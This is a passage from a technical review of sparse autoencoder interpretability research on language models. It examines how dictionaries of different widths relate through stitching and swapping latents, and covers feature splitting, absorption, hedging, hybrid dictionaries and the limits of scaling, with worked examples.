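Adding the 657 novel latents also makes the dictionary less sparse, raising L0 from 35.2 to 53.1. Bussmann and Leask measured this after retraining the decoder, which doesn't affect when latents fire. GPT2-1536 has an L0 of only 39.5 and a lower error than the mixture without retraining. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that training with a weaker sparsity penalty would also give a higher L0 and a lower MSE. A fair test would compare the mixture with a dictionary of 768 latents trained to have an L0 of about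 53.

Even so, the extra activity can't explain the improvement by itself. Latents pointing in random directions would raise the error on average, because they would add length without matching what was missing. The added latents help because they fire on the right tokens and point in roughly the right directions. The objection does show that "missing" has to be understood relative to a level of sparsity. The 768 directions of GPT2-768 would normally be enough to write any vector in a 768-dimensional space exactly, if each latent could take any positive or negative value. The dictionary can't express "make sure" with a few positive activations, which is a lesser limitation than being unable to express it at all.

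Chance differences between training runs could also produce apparently novel latents. A commenter on the 2024 post asked for a comparison of dictionaries with the same width but different random seeds, and the later paper includes one. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents in a dictionary of width 3,072 had a match above 0.7 in a dictionary trained from another seed. About 6% would count as novel without any increase in width, far fewer than the 43% in GPT2-1536.

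The division into novel and reconstruction latents is cruder than the names suggest, because the maximum cosine similarities form a cluster at the high end with a long tail below it. In their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept the 10% reduction as evidence that the narrower dictionary omits information, but point out that the method puts a threshold on a continuous distribution. They also consider it unresolved how the latents relate to the model's own units. The research group EleutherAI uses the same cut-off of 0.7 in its own comparison of SAEs because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder weights suggest different matches. That supports using 0.7 to test whether two latents are the same, which is a slightly different question from whether a feature is missing.

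A feature can also be partly missing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial data containing two orthogonal features. The rarer feature occurred only alongside the more common one, in a fifth of cases. The latent should have represented only the more common feature, but it also included some of the rarer one because this lowered the average reconstruction error. Its cosine similarity with the rarer feature was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the more common one. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, since the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the feature it should have ignored.

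To look for this hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training, alongside copies without the extra latents. A shift in the old latents' decoder directions along the new latents' directions would suggest that the old latents had contained part of the features the new ones learned. In Gemma 2 2B, the old latents shifted more than chance would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In one SAE, a new latent came to represent CSS files linked from web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

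GPT2-768 is a narrow dictionary, so its latents may well contain fragments of features that have no latent of their own. Stitching in a latent for such a feature without retraining would then count these fragments twice and understate how much the latent could contribute. Sorting features into those that GPT2-768 has and those that it lacks is therefore misleading, though this hedging doesn't weaken the case that the dictionary is incomplete.

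### Does more width make a dictionary complete?

Stitching tests a dictionary by adding latents from a wider one, so it can show that the dictionary is incomplete but not that it is complete. Leask and colleagues repeated the additions for the next three doublings in width, up to GPT2-12288, and the novel latents lowered MSE on average each time. Each of the four narrowest dictionaries therefore lacks something that the next one has. GPT2-98304 cannot be tested this way because the series has no wider dictionary.

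The training objective can also cause a dictionary to miss a feature. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives constraints that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and uses them to explain which features it can leave out of its reconstruction. On this account, even perfect training would not guarantee a latent for every feature.

Evidence from larger models suggests that added width does little to change which tokens are hard to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of different widths on Gemma 2 9B. They could predict a wide SAE's error on each token quite accurately by multiplying a narrower SAE's error by a constant. The wide SAEs had smaller errors overall but mostly did poorly in the same contexts. The "make sure" tokens are a small example, since GPT2-1536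 still reconstructs them worse than average.

Curves fitted to the error at different widths also level off above zero. Shi and colleagues report that the curve fitted by Engels and colleagues approaches 18.6% of the variance unexplained at unlimited width. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) varies both the number of latents and the amount of data, and estimates that the variance explained would approach 76.0%; the best observed value was 72.0%. These estimates depend on the model, layer and level of sparsity. Shi and colleagues caution that they are extrapolations beyond the widths anyone measured, not proven limits.

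Some of the remaining error may not consist of missing features. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. In the middle layers, this predictable part shrank as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well, and their latents were harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains fewer unlearned features, in which case adding latents would do little to reduce it.

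## Can latents be swapped between dictionaries of different widths?

Since reconstruction latents mostly duplicate what a narrower dictionary already has, Leask and colleagues also tried swapping, removing the old latents as they inserted the new ones. If reconstruction stays about as good, the two sets of latents do much the same job. Swaps work, but usually for groups of latents rather than single ones, and their effect depends on the other latents in the dictionary.

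### Why latents move in groups

The swaps use the graph of matches, which links a latent in the narrower dictionary to one in the wider dictionary when their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. A connected group contains all the latents you can reach from one another by following links. To swap a group, you replace its latents from the narrower dictionary with those from the wider one. Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity because testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation.

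Some groups are simple, such as the pair of latents for "with". A parent can also be exchanged for its children if they have no other parents. Swapping is harder when a child has two parents. For example, the narrower dictionary might have latents for "blue" and "square", with directions at right angles, while the wider one has latents for "blue square", "other blue things" and "other squares". The direction of "blue square" lies halfway between the two narrow latents, so its cosine with each is 0.707, just enough for a link. "Other blue things" points the same way as "blue", and "other squares" points the same way as "square", so all five latents form one group.

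Suppose also that a blue square contributes one unit along each direction, and that all latents fire exactly when they should. The table gives the squared error and the number of active latents for three objects, counting only their blueness and squareness.

| Latents in use | Blue square | Blue circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", "square" | 0 (2 active) | 0 (1 active) | 0 (1 active) |
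| "Blue square", "other blue things", "square" | 1 (2 active) | 0 (1 active) | 0 (1 active) |
| "Blue square", "other blue things" | 0 (1 active) | 0 (1 active) | 1 (0 active) |
| "Blue square", "other blue things", "other squares" | 0 (1 active) | 0 (1 active) | 0 (1 active) |

Replacing only "blue" with its two children makes the mixed dictionary represent the squareness of a blue square twice. Removing "square" as well fixes this but leaves red squares with no latent. The error returns to zero only when the whole group has been swapped.

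Links can also form long chains, so a group may contain latents that are barely related. Links depend only on direction, so linked latents may not fire on the same tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can also have exactly proportional activations but orthogonal directions. The strong correlation between the two measures in the GPT-2 pair indicates that real latents with a high cosine mostly do fire together, but a swap can still go wrong where they don't.

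Suvorikova and colleagues also describe an ideal split, in which the children all have the parent's direction, divide its tokens among themselves, and fire as strongly as the parent would have. Swapping the parent for these children would leave every reconstruction unchanged. L0 would also stay the same, because exactly one child fires whenever the parent would have.

A swap can lower L0 only if the new latents fire less often in total than the ones they replace. This can happen if a new latent combines two old ones, as "blue square" does, or if the new latents stay off on some tokens where the old ones fired. In the second case, the swap could remove spurious activations or lose part of the reconstruction.

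### From 768 latents to 12,288

Leask and colleagues used additions and swaps to move from GPT2-768 to GPT2-12288 through the three widths in between. At each doubling, they first added the wider dictionary's novel latents one at a time, which raised L0. They then swapped the connected groups one at a time, which lowered L0 on average. In the 2024 version of the experiment, Bussmann and Leask swapped groups in order of cosine similarity.

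Leask and colleagues report that reconstruction changes smoothly as latents from a dictionary of another width are swapped in. If the latents at the two widths were incompatible, reconstruction might get much worse in the middle and recover only near the end. These intermediate mixtures are more informative than the final result, since replacing all of one dictionary with another must produce the other. (A narrow latent with no links belongs to no swap, so it has to be dropped separately for the match to be exact.)

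Three points on the first passage can be pieced together from the published figures:

| Stage | Latents | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-768 | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| After adding the novel latents | 1,425 | 53.1 | about 2.45 |
| GPT2-1536 | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |

Smooth does not mean that the mixtures are good dictionaries, since the middle one is worse than GPT2-1536 on both measures.

Adding the 657 novel latents to GPT2-1536 raises L0 by 17.9, so on average about 18 of them are active on each token. The 879 reconstruction latents account for the remaining 21.6 of the dictionary's total L0 of 39.5. The 768 latents they replace had an L0 of 35.2, so the reconstruction latents fire 39% less often in total, even though there are more of them. If the splits were ideal, this total would not have changed.

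### Do swaps improve reconstruction?

The published accounts seem inconsistent about whether swaps reduce or increase MSE. Leask and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that both the additions and the swaps reduce MSE on average, but in the appendix that swaps generally increase MSE and almost always decrease L0. Bussmann and Leask also reported in 2024 that most individual swaps increase MSE. The abstract of the group's workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, describes the whole transition as having "monotonically decreasing reconstruction error".

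The totals support the main text, at least for the first doubling. MSE falls by about 0.27 during the additions and by another 0.23 during the swaps, so swapping accounts for nearly half of the improvement even though it increases the number of latents by only 111.

This could be consistent with the appendix if a few swaps help a lot while most do slight harm. For example, if 300 swaps each raised MSE by 0.0002 and 100 each lowered it by 0.0029, three quarters of the swaps would be harmful but total MSE would still fall by 0.23. The appendix plot leaves out outliers, so a small number of very helpful swaps could easily be missing from it.

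The order of operations could also matter. Bussmann and Leask write that most swaps raise MSE "individually", which suggests they tested each swap separately on the original narrow dictionary. In the full transition, the novel latents are added before any swap, which can reverse a swap's effect.

Absorption provides a simple example. Suppose the activation on "Monday" consists of 3 units along a general weekday direction and 4 units along a Monday direction at right angles to it. The narrower dictionary has a "weekday" latent that supplies the 3 units on every weekday. The wider dictionary has a "weekday" latent with the same direction, but it stays off on Mondays because a separate "Monday" latent supplies both components. The "Monday" latent has a cosine of 0.6 with "weekday", so it counts as novel.

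| Latents in use on "Monday" | Weekday units | Monday units | Squared error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old "weekday" | 3 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| New "weekday" | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old "weekday" and "Monday" | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| New "weekday" and "Monday" | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the "weekday" latents without adding "Monday" raises the squared error from 16 to 25, but the same swap after adding "Monday" lowers it from 9 to 0. L0 falls by one in both cases.

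This reproduces the whole reported pattern, in which additions lower the error and raise L0, swaps made on their own raise the error and lower L0, and swaps made after the additions lower both. Hedging could have a similar effect, because removing a narrow dictionary's latent also removes any fragments of other features that it contains. If a novel latent already supplies those fragments, the swap removes a duplicate.

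The published results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from outliers and how much from the order of the swaps. Measuring each swap twice, once on the original dictionary and once in sequence, would settle this. The claim that error falls monotonically could hold for every step only if the swaps behave differently in sequence than they do on the original dictionary. Otherwise, it can be true only of the larger stages.

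Together, the reconstruction latents lower the error almost as much as the novel latents do, so they are more than sparser versions of what the narrower dictionary already had.

### The "Frankenstein" dictionaries

Bussmann and Leask also built a hybrid dictionary, which they called Frankenstein's SAE, by adding novel latents from several widths without swapping any out. They started with GPT2-768 and added every latent from GPT2-1536 whose cosine similarity with all existing latents was below 0.7. They then compared GPT2-3072 with the enlarged dictionary, added its novel latents, and continued up the series. Finally, they retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens and left the encoders unchanged.

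The retraining is necessary because the test compares latents only in pairs. Suppose a dictionary already reconstructs one unit along some direction, and five new latents fire on the same token, each adding half a unit along that direction. If each new latent has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction and their remaining components are at right angles to one another, the cosine between any two of them is 0.25. All five pass the test, but the reconstruction now has 3.5 units along that direction instead of one. Bussmann and Leask found that hybrids without retraining started to get worse as they added latents from too many widths, and they attribute this to this kind of over-prediction.

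A retrained hybrid with about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better than GPT2-98304, which has more than twice as many. Bussmann and Leask point out that building the hybrid required training the seven narrower dictionaries, which have 97,536 latents in total. That is about as many as GPT2-98304 has, and the hybrid's decoder also had to be retrained. The hybrid keeps about 41% of the narrower dictionaries' latents and discards the rest because each has a close match among those already in the hybrid.

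The comparison is much less impressive once L0 is taken into account:

| Hybrid dictionary | L0 | Ordinary dictionary of similar width | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,425 latents | 53.1 | GPT2-1536 | 39.5 |
| 10,485 latents | 109.7 | GPT2-12288 | 43.9 |

The text of the 2024 post gives an L0 of 35.0 for GPT2-1536, but its table and the later paper both give 39.5. The hybrid with about 40,000 latents must have an L0 of at least 109.7, because the procedure only adds latents and doesn't change when any of them fire. It therefore uses at least 2.5 times as many latents per token as GPT2-98304.

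With the encoders fixed, retraining the decoder is close to a linear regression that predicts the activation vector from the latents' values. More active latents give this regression more inputs, which usually lower its error if they are useful. If the decoder vectors can change length, retraining could also correct some of the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. A fairer test would give GPT2-98304 the same 100 million tokens of decoder training and compare dictionaries with equal L0.

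This problem is why a commenter on the post advised judging MSE and L0 together as a trade-off. One of the post's authors replied that stitching is not necessarily a good way to improve that trade-off, though tentative experiments suggested that hybrids might be a good starting point for full retraining. The author also argued that low L0 should not be a goal in itself, because researchers use it as a proxy for interpretability for lack of better measures, and that stitching doesn't make individual latents less interpretable.

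The reply is reasonable for individual latents, since their encoders are unchanged and each one fires on the same examples as before. But their decoder directions can change considerably. In two of Bussmann and Leask's examples, the retrained direction has a cosine of only 0.73 or 0.74 with the original, barely enough to count as a match under their rule. Both latents still promote largely the same next tokens.

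The argument works less well for explaining what the model represents on a particular token. Someone using the hybrid with 10,485 latents has to interpret 110 active latents instead of 44, many of which partly duplicate each other. This makes the description harder to use, even if every latent has a clear label.

L0 also affects what latents learn during training. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs trained on artificial data mixed correlated features more severely when their L0 was too low or too high. The best L0 was lower for an SAE with 25 latents for 50 features, because it could not track them all. Even at that L0, some mixing remained because the SAE was too narrow. This is evidence against the idea that L0 is only a proxy, and it also means that a lower L0 is not always better. The encoders of the hybrids' latents were trained at an L0 between 35 and 44, so the high L0 from combining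 them need not cause the same mixing as training an SAE at that level.

Later work made a better-controlled comparison. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined SAEs of the same width and compared them with one wider SAE that had the same total number of latents and comparable sparsity. They used two methods, both of which avoid the over-prediction problem:

- In naive bagging, they averaged the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different random starting points. Each of $J$ SAEs has a weight of $1/J$, so a feature found by all of them counts only once in total.
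- In boosting, they trained each new SAE on the part of the activation that the previous ones had failed to reconstruct.

The combined SAEs reconstructed activations better than the single wide SAE in tests on three language models. Several dictionaries can therefore outperform one large one without simply using more latents per token. These results don't show the same for the Frankenstein hybrids, which combine different widths at full strength and have a much higher L0 than the dictionaries they were compared with.

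### Checks on other models

Bussmann and Leask obtained similar results with two SAEs for layer 3 of Pythia-410M. The wider one has 16,384 latents, twice as many as the narrower one, and its MSE is 20% lower (0.024 compared with 0.030). L0 falls from 51.0 to 43.2, whereas in GPT-2 it rises over the first few doublings. Since adding novel latents can only raise L0, replacing the other latents must lower it by more than the additions raise it.

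The test on Gemma 2 2B used SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public collection. These SAEs have a penalty on the number of active latents instead of an L1 penalty, and each latent has its own learned threshold for firing. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents at layer 12 and again found a smooth transition, with MSE falling from 1.72 to 1.59 and L0 from 43.4 to 41.5. The result suggests that stitching does not depend on the training method used for GPT-2. The comparison does not isolate the effect of width, though, because Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrower SAE on 4 billion tokens and the wider one on 8 billion.

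The lower cut-off of 0.4 that Leask and colleagues needed for Gemma affects swaps more than additions. At a cut-off of 0.7, a latent can link to at most two directions at right angles to each other, but at 0.4 it can link to six. Groups can therefore become much larger and contain latents that are less closely related. In the extreme case, one group could include most of both dictionaries, and swapping it would amount to replacing one SAE with the other. A smooth transition is therefore more informative when the groups are small.

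Suvorikova and colleagues propose a method that does not need a cut-off to define groups. They weight each latent by its mean squared activation, then distribute that weight among the latents of the other dictionary so that the total mismatch is low. If a parent latent split perfectly into seven equally common and equally strong children, each child would receive one seventh of the parent's weight. A latent could match one counterpart mostly and several others slightly, instead of belonging entirely to one group. Their experiments compare SAEs trained from different random starting points in four language models, so they don't show how the method would match latents across the GPT-2 width series.

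### Do the widths fit together?

Latents from dictionaries of different widths can be added together, without any conversion, to reconstruct the same vector. Swapping latents can also take one dictionary to the next width without reconstruction collapsing at the intermediate steps. This would be hard to explain if each SAE had learned an unrelated set of directions.

Latents in dictionaries of different widths don't match one to one. A translation table between GPT2-768 and GPT2-1536 would need entries for whole groups of latents, and which latents belong to a group depends on a cut-off that researchers adjust for each model. In the Monday example, the two "weekday" latents point in the same direction, but one means "any weekday" and the other means "any weekday except Monday". The direction alone doesn't show which meaning applies, and replacing one latent with the other is harmless only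 if the "Monday" latent is included in the swap.

This is evidence against a unique set of latents, since two different sets can describe much the same content and reconstruction error alone may not distinguish them. Comparing their L0 can, usually in favour of the wider dictionary's set. But in the blue square example, that would mean choosing the compound latent over its two simpler parts, so the sparser description would also be less atomic.

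## Why does training split and combine latents, and does this stop at some width?

Training splits and combines latents because both can lower the L1 penalty without making the reconstruction worse. A wider dictionary has more room for both. In theory, this continues until nearly every distinct direction in the training data has its own latent, and the GPT-2 series is far from that point. In some experiments on small artificial datasets, the process levels off much earlier.

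### Why one combined latent costs less than two

Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive to combine latents with a network that represents objects in three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every object with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active.

Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and have length 1, and a blue square contributes one unit along each. Two separate latents activate at strength 1 each, for a total penalty of 2 (times the coefficient $\lambda$). A combined latent, whose direction also has length 1 and points halfway between them, activates at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the length of their sum. It produces the same vector with 29% less penalty. The reduction grows with the number of parts, since the penalty for $k$ equal parts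 at right angles is $k$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{k}$ with one combined latent.

Combined latents take up more of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 basic latents but 100 combined ones, so a narrow dictionary doesn't have room for many combinations. A wider dictionary can use its extra latents for the most common combinations.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, pointed out that latents for combinations can also take the place of latents for rare features. Suppose a dictionary has room for three latents and the network has three features, two of which often occur together while the third is rare. The dictionary could have one latent per feature, or it could have latents for the first feature alone, the second alone, and the two together, and miss the third. If every feature has strength 1, the third always occurs alone, and $\lambda$ is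 0.1, the second arrangement has the lower loss once the pair is about 16 times as common as the third feature.

A fourth latent won't necessarily represent the rare feature. The first two features may occur in varying proportions, and one combined direction matches only one proportion exactly. Till argued that training might use the extra latent for a second mixture of the same two features.

On this account, splitting and combining can be the same event. Till reinterpreted Bricken and colleagues' latent for "the" in mathematical writing as a possible combination of two network features, one for the word "the" and one for mathematical prose. A wider dictionary could add a third feature, such as topology or abstract algebra. Someone comparing widths would then see a broad latent split into narrower ones, even though the network had no finer feature for "the".

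### A toy model and a dispute about its features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on a network whose inputs they designed. Each input contained one of two x features and one of two y features. The network compressed these four features into two dimensions, with the x features pointing in opposite directions along one axis and the y features pointing in opposite directions along the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the compressed vectors.

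The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, each representing a pair of features. When the x and y features in an input always had equal strength, only one of the five SAEs shown learned any of the original directions. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly.

A commenter objected that the first dataset contains only pairs. If the two strengths are always equal, every data point lies on a diagonal, and nothing in the SAE's training data singles out the original axes. One of the post's authors agreed that the features in this data were not the ones they had intended.

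The second dataset is more useful because its points fill a square. Four latents along the original axes can reconstruct every point exactly, and so can four along the diagonals. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 with the original axes and 0.94 with the diagonals. This advantage is small and depends on how often the features occur alone. For inputs with only one feature, the average penalty is 0.5 with the original axes and 0.71 with the diagonals, so the original axes give a lower penalty overall if more than about 22% of inputs are of this kind. A dictionary of eight latents could include both sets, with each input encoded by whichever set gives it the lower penalty.

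These experiments support Till's claim about the loss, but they also show how hard it is to call a result wrong. The SAE is trained only on activations. If a network never separates two properties in its activations, a researcher's belief that they are separate features must come from something other than those activations.

### How absorption lowers the penalty

Absorption, as when a "weekday" latent stays off on Mondays, lowers the penalty in a similar way. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A Is for Absorption* and derived why it happens. Shi and colleagues give a compact version of the argument.

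Take a parent feature ("dog") with direction $w_1$ and a child feature ("labrador") with direction $w_2$. The directions are at right angles and have length 1, and both features have strength 1 when present. Since every labrador is a dog, the activation is 0, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$. Now consider a family of two-latent dictionaries, indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot x\big), \quad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot x), \quad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

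At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. As $\delta$ rises, the "dog" latent fires less on labradors and the "labrador" latent supplies more of the dog direction. On a labrador, the two contributions are $(1-\delta)w_1$ and $w_2 + \delta w_1$, which always add up to $w_1 + w_2$. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of a labrador and $p_{10}$ that of any other dog, the expected penalty is

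$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily until $\delta$ reaches 1. The "dog" latent then never fires on labradors, and the "labrador" latent stands for both properties.

The derivation lets $d_2$ grow longer than 1, but the GPT-2 dictionaries fix its length at 1. The "labrador" latent therefore has to activate more strongly, and the penalty on a labrador falls from 2 to 1.41. These are the same figures as for the blue square, because the absorbing latent is a combined latent. The other latent now means "dog, but not a labrador".

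Real hierarchies have exceptions, and the same setup shows how much they matter. Suppose the child feature also occurs without its parent, with probability $p_{01}$. On those inputs, the "labrador" latent wrongly adds $\delta$ units of dog, for a squared error of $\delta^2$. The best value of $\delta$ is then

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a child that occurs equally often with and without its parent has a $\delta$ of only 0.05. If it occurs with its parent 20 times as often as without, absorption is complete. A few exceptions therefore aren't enough to prevent it.

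Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. Shi and colleagues describe one latent that detects words beginning with S fairly well but does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect vanished when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the latent's contribution. This is good evidence that the "short" latent had replaced the S latent in signalling the first letter of that word.

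Average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with both width and sparsity. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on three hand-set thresholds, and the tests cover only spelling. Still, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem. In SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs that Shi and colleagues review, widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every type of SAE. It also worsened absorption for every type except Matryoshka SAEs, whose training imposes a hierarchy.

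### A thousand latents for two clusters

Combinations and absorption both start from several features that occur together. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that splitting can lower the loss even without such features. Their example used two clusters in 100 dimensions, each a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents. This held for every penalty coefficient up to about 7, and more data would not change it, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

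The 1,000 latents have an advantage because the points within a cluster differ from one another. The loss counts these differences as error even if they are only noise, and extra latents can reproduce some of them. This is over-splitting if one regards the two clusters as the only features, but the loss penalizes missed noise and missed finer features alike.

Makelov and colleagues also found over-splitting in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which two people are named, one name is repeated, and the model should predict the other. These sentences differ in whether the repeated name or the other one comes first, and at least ten latents in their SAEs together represented this two-valued property. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no apparent theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the model.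 If they don't, the SAE has split a two-valued feature into latents that have no meaning individually.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The absorption derivation covers one family of two-latent dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary outside that family could keep "dog" and "labrador" separate and still have the lowest loss. Dorrell rules this out for an idealised SAE that can choose the best activations for every token, without the limits of a one-step encoder.

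The argument asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change can lower its loss. For a parent and a child latent whose directions have cosine $\cos\theta$, one necessary condition is

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\text{largest activation of the child while the parent is off}}{\text{average activation of the child over all tokens}}$$

If the child never fires without the parent, the right-hand side is zero, so the condition holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical. Otherwise, moving a little of the parent's content into the child lowers the penalty, as in the labrador example. A latent that fires only when another does therefore cannot exist at an optimum.

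Latents for mutually exclusive categories easily satisfy the condition if their directions are at right angles and the whole group is sometimes off. A hierarchy can therefore become stable in two ways. It can split completely, with one latent for each breed of dog, or it can keep a general dog latent that covers only the breeds without their own latent. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

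Dorrell tested the condition on the 24,576-latent SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small that Bloom released in February 2024, which is a different SAE from GPT2-24576 in the width series. Among the 3,700 latents active on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again with no violations. Dorrell also found no violations in a partial search of larger groups, which tested up to 100 latents against one other latent.

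The condition can fail in practice. Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers, where it was not meant to work, and found 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. French, German and code also produced violations at layer 8.

Even so, the test is easy to pass. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens has an average activation of about 1% of its usual strength, because the average includes the zeros. If its direction is at right angles to the parent's, it passes by firing that weakly on a single token where the parent is off. The test also leaves out almost two thirds of the dictionary, including the rarest latents, which are the most likely to be narrow children of broader ones. It shows that strict hierarchies are absent among the more active latents, as the theory predicts, but gives little evidence of how close the SAE is to an optimum.

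Under the condition, the three all-day latents in GPT2-98304 could coexist with its seven single-day latents if each single-day latent sometimes fires while an all-day latent is off. Dorrell didn't test that dictionary.

The four narrowest dictionaries of the width series, from GPT2-768 to GPT2-6144, appear only in a separate test of reconstruction errors. An optimal dictionary leaves no error that one of its existing latents could take over with a net benefit. At every width tested, the errors on ordinary web text were at most 35% of the size that would violate this condition. On code, 18 latents in GPT2-768 violated it, by a factor of up to 1.9. If a dictionary passes, changing its existing latents would improve it little, but adding new ones could still be worthwhile.

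### What happens with unlimited width

To see where splitting would end, suppose a token activates two latents with different directions. A new latent pointing from the decoder bias to that token's activation could produce the same reconstruction with less total activation. This extends the blue square argument to any two latents and any token. With no limit on the number of latents, the lowest possible loss can be reached with at most one active latent per token.

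Two things keep the number of latents below the number of tokens. Tokens on the same ray from the bias can share a latent, since they differ only in strength. Tokens very close to the bias don't need one, because using a latent would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. Dorrell shows that, apart from these cases, each ray of data can have its own latent. A commenter on Till's post had similarly noted in 2024 that unlimited width and data would allow perfect reconstruction with perfect sparsity.

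Splitting stops early if the data lies on only a few rays. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents, one for each arm, became active. In the colour and shape example, if each of the nine possible objects always has the same strength, splitting stops at nine latents, one for each object, rather than at six, one for each colour and shape. If blueness and squareness vary independently, every ratio of the two is a new ray, so splitting doesn't stop at any small number of latents.

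There is also a simple test for whether one more latent could help. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the error on some token. A new latent that points along $r$ and fires only on this token, with activation $a$, changes the token's loss by

$$a^2 - 2a\lVert r \rVert + \lambda a$$

For small $a$, this is negative whenever $\lVert r \rVert > \lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ is the L1 coefficient. Splitting can therefore continue until the error on every token has norm at most $\lambda/2$. Dorrell proves that if a dictionary meets this condition and no small change to it lowers the loss, then no dictionary of any width has a lower loss.

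Dorrell didn't apply this test to GPT-2, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The limit on the error is about 3% of the activation's size, a fixed share because Bloom's code divides the squared error by that size. The February SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about 37% of the activation's size, or twelve times the limit. The other SAEs in the series can't be much closer to the limit, since the MSE of GPT2-98304 is only 14% lower than that of GPT2-24576, which makes the typical error about 7% smaller. To reach the limit, an SAE would have to explain roughly 99.9% of the variance on every token.

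If no two of the 300 million training tokens shared a ray, the ideal dictionary could need about 3,000 times as many latents as GPT2-98304. Real training would probably stall much earlier, because a one-step encoder can't always make a latent fire on only one token, and very rare latents have few training examples. A better encoder or more data would move this limit, so reaching it wouldn't mean that the dictionary had found all the model's features.

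### Curved features can use up latents

A feature manifold is a feature that needs more than one dimension, such as the arc of years among the calendar latents. A dictionary can cover one with many latents, each representing a short stretch of it.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether such features could take up most of a wide dictionary. They model training as allocating latents among features. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so frequency falls faster with $i$ when $\alpha$ is larger. Giving $n$ latents to a feature reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$, so when $\beta$ is small, each additional latent reduces the loss only a little, but adding more continues to help for a long time.

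If every feature is a simple on-or-off direction, one latent is enough for each, and widening the dictionary adds features in order of frequency. With curved features, the outcome depends on the two exponents. When $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

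because common manifolds take most of the new latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 128 times as wide, the full range of the GPT-2 series, would find only about 30 times as many features. Even one manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on the shape of the features. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. On higher-dimensional spheres, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in strength, as real features usually do, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

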